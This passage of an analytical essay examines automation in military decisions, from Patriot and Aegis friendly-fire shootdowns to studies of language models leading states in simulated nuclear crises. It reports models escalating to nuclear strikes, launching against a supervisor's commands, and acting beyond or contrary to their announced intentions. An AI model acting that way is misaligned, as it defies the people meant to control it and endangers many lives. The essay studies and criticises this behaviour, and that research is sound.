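Those rules have to suit the place where the software applies them. According to Hawley, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are also friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. Units then used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley urged caution in 1992 but, by his own account, had no effect.

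### Two aircraft that Patriot classified as missiles

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

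Patriot's computers show their conclusions as icons on a screen and send friendly aircraft a coded request to identify themselves, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF). Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so the crew believed their own battery was under attack. They had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*.

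The crew therefore had little to check besides the icon, which was wrong, and the IFF reply, which was missing. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars and sometimes a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters. Another minute would have helped only if the crew could have reached someone with better information.

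After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so his order had the same effect as an order to fire. The first launcher to become ready fired a missile that destroyed the F/A-18. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment.

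An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that unfair, since both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

Patriot's error rate depends on whether the shootdowns are compared with all coalition flights or only with Patriot engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Enemy missiles were rare among the objects in view, like the missile launchers among thousands of vehicles. The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why the batteries were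 shooting at aircraft at all, when almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British.

The Board said there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The air defence systems lacked a common picture of the sky. And Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Board acknowledged that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but the 2003 war had few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

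The Board expected future wars to be more demanding, with missiles and aircraft arriving at the same time, and recommended more operator oversight and control for them. This is awkward for advocates of speed because heavier attacks require faster reactions but also make identification harder, and Patriot had failed at identification.

### An airliner that was climbing

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that Captain Rogers decided to fire 7 minutes and 5 seconds after the ship's radar detected the aircraft and about four minutes after he learned of it. Once it came within ten miles, he had less than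 a minute to decide. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

Tapes from the ship's Aegis system correctly show the aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor, transmitting the transponder code that Bandar Abbas had given it. But Rogers's crew told him it was an F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

The error began when an operator briefly picked up a military transponder signal, perhaps from another aircraft on the ground, and identified the airliner as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification. Another crew member then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts attributed this to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects data that don't fit what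 they already believe. Rogers's main air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console, but he passed on the reports without looking at it.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different explanation. Flight 655 first carried the track number 4474. The computer then gave it another number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the Navy jet instead of Flight 655. A Naval Postgraduate School study, *The Vicennes incident*, examines how far such a mix-up could explain the error. Stress and the reused number could both have contributed, because a crew expecting an attack had little reason to question a report of one.

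Senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. If the chairman was right, correct altitude reports might not have saved the airliner.

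An automatic Aegis might still have shot down Flight 655, even though the sensors were right and the people were wrong. According to the chairman, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and the crew had already designated the flight "unidentified assumed hostile". A rule to shoot at any such aircraft that came within ten miles and ignored warnings would have destroyed the flight without any human misreading, unless the rule also required the aircraft to be descending. A simple program that compared the spoken reports with the recorded altitude could have exposed the contradiction in a second, and it would have needed no authority to fire.

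The equipment also made the crew's mistake easier. The large screens Rogers watched could not show altitude in real time, and the chairman recommended adding that feature. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that decisions about software design and procurement, sometimes made decades earlier, made the crews of both Vincennes and the Patriot batteries more likely to fail. By his account, the usual contrast between machine failure in 2003 and human failure in 1988 is too simple.

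Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain correctly judged it to be an airliner. He didn't tell the captain of Vincennes, because he assumed that Vincennes's more advanced Aegis radar gave a better picture.

### Recent air-defence errors

Ships now carry much newer versions of Aegis, but some of the same problems recur. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman because they mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and another narrowly missed the second jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found the incident entirely avoidable.

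The strike group had just spent hours fending off Houthi drones and missiles. A new shift had taken over in the ship's combat information centre without knowing that its IFF system was malfunctioning, so the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew should still have been able to tell from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. The data link with other units also kept dropping out, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile and was the first on its staff to see that something was seriously wrong, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

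In March 2026, during the Iran campaign, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026, *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*). People familiar with the initial findings later said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired the missiles, although Central Command had not confirmed this (Ryan, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*). An Iranian drone had just killed six American troops in Kuwait, and the Kuwaiti forces were on edge, a source told the Wall Street Journal (The Daily Beast, 2026, *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*). By September, a Congressional Research Service count listed all three aircraft as lost to friendly fire (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*).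 Some commentators quickly drew lessons about automated weapons from the incident, for example in New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, but if the reports about the pilot are right, it is instead evidence about how frightened people act.

Defenders can also hold fire when they should shoot. In January 2024 a drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for a returning American drone (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). An automatic system with a strict rule might have fired in time, but it might also have shot down the American drone.

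### The conditions for automatic fire

Armed forces have accepted automatic fire despite such errors when the system attacks a narrow class of targets with a physical signature, operates in a limited area for a limited period, and has been tested at length, and when delay would do extreme harm. A general language model that chooses targets or plans for a commander fails most of these conditions.

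The Phalanx gun deals with one kind of problem, a fast object about to hit the ship. A language model asked for targets in a district might propose a bridge, a telephone exchange and a man in a car, each for a different reason. Officers can write down in advance which missile speeds and headings the gun should fire on, but not which of the model's answers they would accept. They also can't check the rule the model follows, because it doesn't exist in a form a person could inspect.

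An air-defence gun can endanger only the area within its range, even if its software fails, and its crew can switch it off once the attack is over. Targeting for the Iran campaign, by contrast, covered a whole country for weeks. A language model has no built-in range, so an armed force has to limit it by withholding access and weapons.

Air defence has its clearest advantage in the physical signatures of its targets. Radar measures speed and path directly, and few harmless objects fall from the sky like a ballistic missile. Even so, interference created a false missile track in 2003. No sensor measures whether a building is a barracks or a school, because that depends on who uses it. The software has to infer the use from pictures and records that may be wrong, as in Minab.

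Long testing has not made air defence safe. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software, which grew worse the longer the computer ran, let a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. According to Ding, specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect operators to run the system for so long without restarting it. Decades of use exposed such faults, but the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for fielding new language models is too short for that. Haste has affected air defence too. India deployed its AI-powered Akashteer network in 2024 before it had fully codified its procedures, as Kreps (2025) notes in *AI on the Frontline*. ARI wants systems certified before the Pentagon awards a contract, arguing that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

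Harm from delay is the only one of these conditions that a targeting tool sometimes meets, as when a launcher is about to fire. Most strikes and nearly all plans can wait minutes for a check, and they should under the test that weighs harm from delay against harm from error. A targeting tool's mistakes can also do more harm. An interceptor that correctly destroys a missile kills nobody, and one that chases debris is wasted. A targeting tool chooses people and buildings, so an error can kill a family, and even a correct choice may kill bystanders.

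The record of Phalanx and Patriot is therefore weak evidence for giving authority to language models. A model that takes eight seconds to answer would also be too slow for many of the interceptions where the argument for speed is strongest.

### Drone swarms

Advocates reply that cheap drones will leave units across much more of the battlefield with as little time to react as missile defence crews have. Supply depots, artillery crews and infantry platoons may all face dozens of drones at once. Aaron McLean, a national security analyst, told CBS News that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive over a few hours, "no human team can decide in real time" which to intercept.

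How far he is right depends on how close together the drones arrive. If 300 drones come at an even rate over three hours, one crew has 36 seconds for each, and ten crews working in parallel have six minutes. That's hard work, but people could do it. If the same 300 arrive within ten minutes, one crew has two seconds for each drone, and ten crews have 20 seconds. An attacker can choose the second pattern, so defenders need an automatic mode for it.

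Drones are slower than missiles. One that flies at 50 metres per second and comes into view 10 km away takes more than three minutes to arrive. Drones are difficult to defend against because many can attack at once and, even more, because they are hard to identify. A ballistic missile has a distinctive path, but an enemy drone may look much like a friendly one on radar, a problem the defenders at Tower 22 may have faced. Swarms therefore make delay more dangerous, but they also lack the clear physical signature that made automatic fire tolerable against missiles.

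Better design can reduce this conflict. Hawley mainly complained that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could intervene. A system could fire automatically at objects that resemble nothing but a missile and ask a person about the rest. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which a drone force could use too. Kreps suggests that a system could act immediately on high-confidence identifications and refer medium-confidence ones to a person. That would let people concentrate on doubtful cases, but only if the confidence scores are accurate, and Patriot indicated no significant doubt when it classified a Tornado as a missile.

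The reply is persuasive for defence against the drones themselves. Some of its advocates want to extend it to attack, since the best time to stop a swarm is before it takes off. A launch crew about to release 200 drones is an urgent target. A commander could reasonably approve in advance an automatic strike on one specific empty field if drones begin to rise from it. But crews can also launch from lorries parked in a town, where a strike would be just as urgent and the software would have to tell those lorries from all the others.

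## Language models in command of simulated crises

A missile may sink a warship that waits a minute too long. But in a crisis between two states that aren't yet fighting, waiting may prevent a war by giving each side time to explain itself or back down. Researchers have tested how language models handle such crises by having them play the leaders of states.

Hardly anyone proposes to let a model decide on nuclear war. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision, including the United States and China, which affirmed it jointly. But a model can still influence the decision by drafting the options or assessing the enemy's intentions, and crises also involve many smaller decisions that these promises don't cover.

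### Earlier crisis games

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play through a 14-day crisis. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight nations, and each day every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training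 rewards the kind they prefer.

Those models are now obsolete, but in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later ones. According to Fujimoto and Benz, better reasoning did not reduce this behaviour, and models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

Judging whether a model is worse than the officers it would advise or replace requires a human comparison as well as the model's escalation rate. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive and that they shift when the scenario changes.

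### How Payne's games worked

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash and published the results in February 2026. The results had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science reported them in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, one with more warheads and better technology, the other with a much larger army. The games used seven crisis scenarios, including a test of alliances and a race for minerals.

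In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides did this at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. The models had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

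The program then shifted territory towards the side whose action had the higher value, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an "accident", in which the program raised the chosen action by up to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

These rules favoured escalation. A side that chose sanctions while its opponent chose a nuclear strike automatically lost territory, and deaths did not affect the score. Payne finds it alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. This is less surprising given that conceding usually meant losing territory and saved nothing that the game scored.

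The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation. The percentages are based on 14 records per model, because Payne counted both sides of the game a model played against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | Limited nuclear use or higher (450+) | Threat against cities or higher (850+) | All-out nuclear attack (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
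| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but this counts every action valued at 450 or more. His scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual strike on a military target, so some of those games may contain only threats. The university's announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the same percentage to signalling, a much milder step. (Payne also gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides signalled.)

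The last column is misleading too. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule raised both to the maximum, an all-out attack, which GPT-5.2 never chose itself. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack, on turn 4 of a scenario where it had been told that hesitation meant annihilation. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rightly objects that Payne's charts mix accidents with the models' own choices. Jacobs's press article, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, presents the accidents in 86 percent of games as models exceeding their own reasoning, although the program had imposed them.

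The models also differed in how far an opponent could trust their announcements. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. Claude's conduct at low stakes was a poor guide to what it did at higher stakes. Its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range, from a nuclear test to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time.

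### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Average value of its actions | 78 | 200 |
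| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Records with an action of 450 or more | 17% | 100% |

A value of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 lies between a threat against cities and a final warning. Deadlines didn't have this effect on Claude or Gemini. The average value of Claude's actions rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for rare earth deposits. Mining permits were due to expire on turn 15, and the side with more territory would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", weighed the risk of retaliation against "certain strategic defeat", and ordered a tactical nuclear strike, which won the game. In another game, GPT-5.2's government faced overthrow, and for 18 turns the model mostly did less than it threatened.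 On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it called "controlled", but an accident escalated them into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional offensive. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* quotes GPT-5.2 calling its acceptance of risk under a deadline "high but rational under existential stakes".

GPT-5.2 acted far more aggressively when it expected no further chance to act. The deadlines counted turns rather than minutes, so the model was never short of time to think, and faster reasoning would not have given it more turns. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models reason badly in a hurry.

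Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-5.2 took an action of 450 or more in one of its six records without a deadline and in all eight with one. If those nine cases had fallen at random among the 14 records, they would have included all eight deadline records about 3 times in 1,000. The larger problem, which Payne acknowledges, is that the deadline games also used different scenarios. The prompt for the threatened government included the statement that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation, while the games without a deadline concerned alliances and shifts of power. A model might escalate more in response to those words even with unlimited turns.

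Payne's closest comparison of play with and without an enforced deadline is the scenario in which the opponent seems about to strike first. In early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even though the prompt said that survival required striking first. With the deadline enforced, it escalated to at least a final nuclear warning. The story was the same in both cases, but this is only one of seven scenarios. GPT-5.2's restraint fairly clearly depended on its situation, but it is less clear how much of the change the deadline alone caused.

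### Attempts to make models escalate less

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical training could restrain a model. They reran the peaceful starting scenario from Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to control. One of their changes was to lower the model's "temperature", which makes its choice of words less random, and the others added short texts to the prompt. They ran each version ten times and scored the nations' actions from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear attack.

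| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation in each simulation, or about six across all ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

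They do show that users can exert substantial control with little effort. But the score measures only escalation, so a nation that gave up everything it was supposed to defend would get a very good score. The nations still escalated over the 14 days, with a final score of 6.5 under the best instruction and 11.1 without it. And if fewer than 50 words can more than halve a model's aggression, other words can presumably increase it. Whoever writes the prompt then makes part of the decision, perhaps months before the crisis and without knowing what it will be about.

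Drinkall's benchmark measured legal and moral risk rather than escalation. The three models chose civilian targets, and they accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. The average casualty value of their chosen strikes, a measure of expected civilian deaths, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that asks a model for a single decision would miss this rise. The models breached the rule against attacking civilian objects at rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 percent, so a military's choice of supplier affects how much of this risk it accepts.

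### Sensitivity to wording, country and language

Results from single decisions can be much more reassuring. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues from CSIS and Scale AI gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Adding two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points. Payne's figures evidently don't apply to a model answering one question with no opponent and no score. But a low rate on one question doesn't show what the model would do after losing ground for 14 turns.

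The answers were also unstable. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Sound advice can't explain these differences, because the runs were identical. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear options was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States in the same situations. Some of that difference may be sound advice, since the two countries' nuclear doctrines differ.

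*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that a model's decision to launch a nuclear weapon can depend on the language it is prompted or told to reason in. The test made launching a certain win with no retaliation, and its prompt never mentioned civilians or morality. In a version where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when prompted in English and never when prompted in Japanese. When the prompt stayed in English but included an order to reason in a particular language, the model launched in 93 percent of runs if that language was English and 37 percent if it was Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every language and scenario. It is hard to see how an armed force could give authority to a model whose decision on a nuclear strike depends so much on one word in its prompt.

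### How far the results can be trusted

Sceptics object that these models were playing a role. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of high risk, and the models may have just acted that part well, although each model played both leaders. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but answered when the strike was presented as a move in a board game. The games therefore probably overstate how readily a model would recommend such a strike when asked directly. But a military system also assigns a model a role and a goal, and its users may well describe a real decision as an exercise.

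Another complaint is that models helped to score the games. This applies to Rivera's design, in which a language model wrote the daily summary of the results of the nations' actions. Payne's games used a fixed formula to determine changes in territory, but the formula rewarded escalation, which is a different problem.

Nobody dies in a simulation, so a model may treat nuclear war as just another move. Human players face no real danger either, so comparing a model with experts under the same rules is more informative than its score alone. Tong Zhao of Princeton suggested, in comments Jacobs reports, that models may not understand stakes as people do. If he is right, real stakes wouldn't necessarily make them more careful. Games have also revealed failings other than recklessness. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on an Arctic war game for NATO defence attachés, warns that its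 AI opponent behaved in a highly rationalized way that could understate leaders' psychology and political volatility.

The companies have since replaced most of these models, and the percentages above are little guide to how their successors would behave. Elbaum and Panter note that the versions offered to governments are often based on off-the-shelf models. That is a good reason to test the government versions with their own instructions and data, but it doesn't show that they share every fault.

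A more lasting reply is that a decision-maker should not be sensitive to wording or deadlines. This is right about wording, but a real deadline changes the situation, and a human leader with one chance left might also take a risk that would have been foolish the day before. GPT-5.2 correctly treated the turn as its last. A commander should still worry that it used a nuclear weapon over mining permits and that it took the deadline from a sentence in its prompt. An adversary who could plant a false deadline in the data might provoke the same change in behavior.

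### What a pause is worth

Suppose a state sees its rival moving missile launchers out of their bases, and can strike now or wait a day. Let *q* be the chance that the rival explains the move or withdraws the launchers during the pause, *W* the harm of the war that a strike would start, and *L* the extra harm if the rival was going to attack anyway and the pause has let it go first. Waiting is better when

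*q* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

If going second would make the war one-tenth worse, *L* is *W*/10, and waiting is better when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. For a ship with a missile on its way, *q* is practically zero, because the missile won't turn back however long the crew waits.

A fast tool can do little to raise *q*. If the rival's leaders need six hours to meet, agree on an answer and get orders to their units, nothing they decide can affect a response made after ten minutes. The danger grows if both sides respond automatically. With a move every ten minutes, their software could exchange 36 moves before the first message from either leadership arrived, and each move might look like a reasonable answer to the one before. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn of such faster escalation spirals and of leaders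 overwhelmed with information.

In Payne's simulations, models sometimes escalated by accident. The prompt then invited the model responsible to consider telling its opponent that the escalation was unintended. None ever did, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In a real crisis, a pause might allow a telephone call to clear up such a mistake, provided that someone makes the call and the other side hasn't already responded.

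Waiting can also be risky. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, partly because they learned that they could escalate without a response. Payne's scoring exaggerated the harm from restraint, but a real rival can exploit it too. Still, a leader can pause without giving way. When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers initially favoured bombing the sites. After days of discussion, he ordered a naval blockade, which put pressure on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and gave him time to withdraw the missiles. The recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers during the crisis totalled 43 hours. One success doesn't show that delay generally works, and Payne points out that every nuclear crisis in the historical record ended without nuclear use.

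None of the experiments is a good measure of the value of waiting. Payne's games gave no credit for avoiding war, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice answers left out private signals and requests for more information, which a cautious adviser might suggest first.

Zhao expects military planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. If so, they would rely on it most in the conditions where GPT-5.2 was most aggressive. During a pause, AI can still quickly check whether the same launchers moved during last year's exercise, or draft a message to the other side. But if an officer tells a model that a decision is due by six o'clock, the model may be unable to tell whether the launchers will be ready to fire then or a minister expects a briefing. The officer should find out which before asking the model what to do.

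## Law, responsibility and suppliers' limits

Premise 5, that authority may properly pass to the tools, depends on whether the law lets a commander hand over the decision and on who would answer for the tools' mistakes. An armed force would need to know both before giving a targeting tool decision authority, even if tests proved that the tool made fewer mistakes than any officer.

### What the law asks of an attacker

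The law of armed conflict gives attackers three main duties, which Outlook India summarizes in an October 2026 explainer on autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians (distinction), refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive incidental harm to civilians (proportionality), and take feasible precautions to protect civilians (precaution). The fullest statement of these duties is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts the three duties as customary law, which binds even states that haven't ratified the treaty.

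Article 57 of the protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. That duty falls on people, so a tool can't discharge it. A tool can still do much of the work required, though the amount varies from one duty to another.

AI analysis can help a lot with distinction by comparing a site with records and recent pictures. It usually returns a score. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a recommended target with a confidence of 0.94. If that score is accurate, about 6 in 100 such targets are not what the software takes them for. The law gives no figure for acceptable doubt, but Article 52 says that when there is doubt about whether a school or a house is in military use, the attacker must presume that it isn't. A commander might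 reasonably accept 0.94 for a radar station in the desert and reject it for a house.

Proportionality is much harder to automate. Software can estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, but the commander has to compare that number with the military advantage expected from the strike, and the two have no common unit. Two competent commanders could disagree about whether destroying one launcher justifies a serious risk to five people. Without a set of correct answers to check against, testers can't calculate an error rate for a tool that makes this comparison. Lyngaas reports that the technology isn't ready to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that experts say people should never hand that judgment over.

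American forces have used thresholds for expected civilian deaths to decide which strikes needed a more senior officer's approval. A commander could also set a limit for software to apply, such as no more than two expected civilian deaths for a launcher, but would then be judging proportionality early and without the facts of each strike. The launcher may be the enemy's last or one of two hundred, and its value can change within an hour. A preset limit may be good enough for an hour in one valley, but it is unlikely to be good enough for a month across a whole country.

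Speed matters most to the duty to take feasible precautions, but it supports delegation less than one might expect, because faster analysis also raises the standard of verification wherever there is time to use it. "Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ship's crew with 50 seconds to act can't do much checking, and the law doesn't require more than they can do. But a program that can compare 1,000 sites with their latest images in three hours makes feasible a check that used to take weeks. A commander who has such a program and doesn't use it is in a worse legal position than one who never had it.

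Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive, so a person or system has to be able to notice this. Outlook India points out that a person may switch on a weapon with only a general target profile, without knowing which object it will hit or when, and that civilians may enter the area in the meantime.

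None of this forbids automatic fire as such. Officers who switch on a Phalanx gun know roughly what it will shoot at, where and for how long, so they can make the legal judgments beforehand. The law seems to allow commanders to decide early if they know enough at the time to judge the attacks that will follow. Nobody knows enough to make that judgment for a language model that picks targets in a city.

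Software that can only prevent attacks raises fewer legal problems. The Cove mentions a 2018 proposal by Australian researchers for "minimally-just autonomy", in which weapons would recognize protected objects and signs of surrender and refrain from attacking.

### Who answers for a mistake

The best-known argument against delegation comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he argues that nobody can be when a weapon chooses its own targets. The programmers couldn't predict its choices and may have warned the buyer about its limits. The commander sent it into battle but couldn't control which target it chose. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such a weapon is wrong. He compares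 it to using child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them but understand too little to take the blame.

The usual reply, and the Pentagon's official position, is that the commander who delegates remains responsible. An official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The Cove relies on Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, which require commanders to prevent and repress breaches by the people under them. A tool isn't a subordinate under those articles, but the case against the commander is, if anything, simpler, because the commander chose to use it.

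A gunner who fires into thick fog and hits a bus is wrong to fire because he can't see what he might hit. In the same way, a weapon's unpredictability makes a commander's decision to use it harder to defend. Contrary to what Sparrow suggests, it doesn't shift the blame away from the commander.

This answers Sparrow when the commander knew, or could have found out, that the tool was unreliable. It is less convincing when the commander had good reason to trust the tool. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an investigation into the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI behind it. Suppose a well-tested tool is wrong about one target in 1,000, and a commander approves 1,000 targets. On average, one of those strikes will be wrong even though nobody acted unreasonably. Sparrow's gap is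 real in that case, but it also exists when a trusted human source makes an honest mistake, which armies have long tolerated. The state still has to answer for what its forces do, and whoever decided that one error in 1,000 was acceptable can be asked to defend that decision.

A bigger danger is that an armed force holds someone formally responsible for a decision they had no real chance to make. The commander in The Cove's example has 90 seconds to authorize a strike. An ally supplied the model, and an intelligence cell the commander has never met spent 16 hours building the picture of the target. The legal adviser has 30 seconds to give an opinion. The article proposes a script of five questions for the adviser, including whether the target is lawful on evidence held independently of the AI. That is the right question, but the adviser would have only about six seconds for each of the five.

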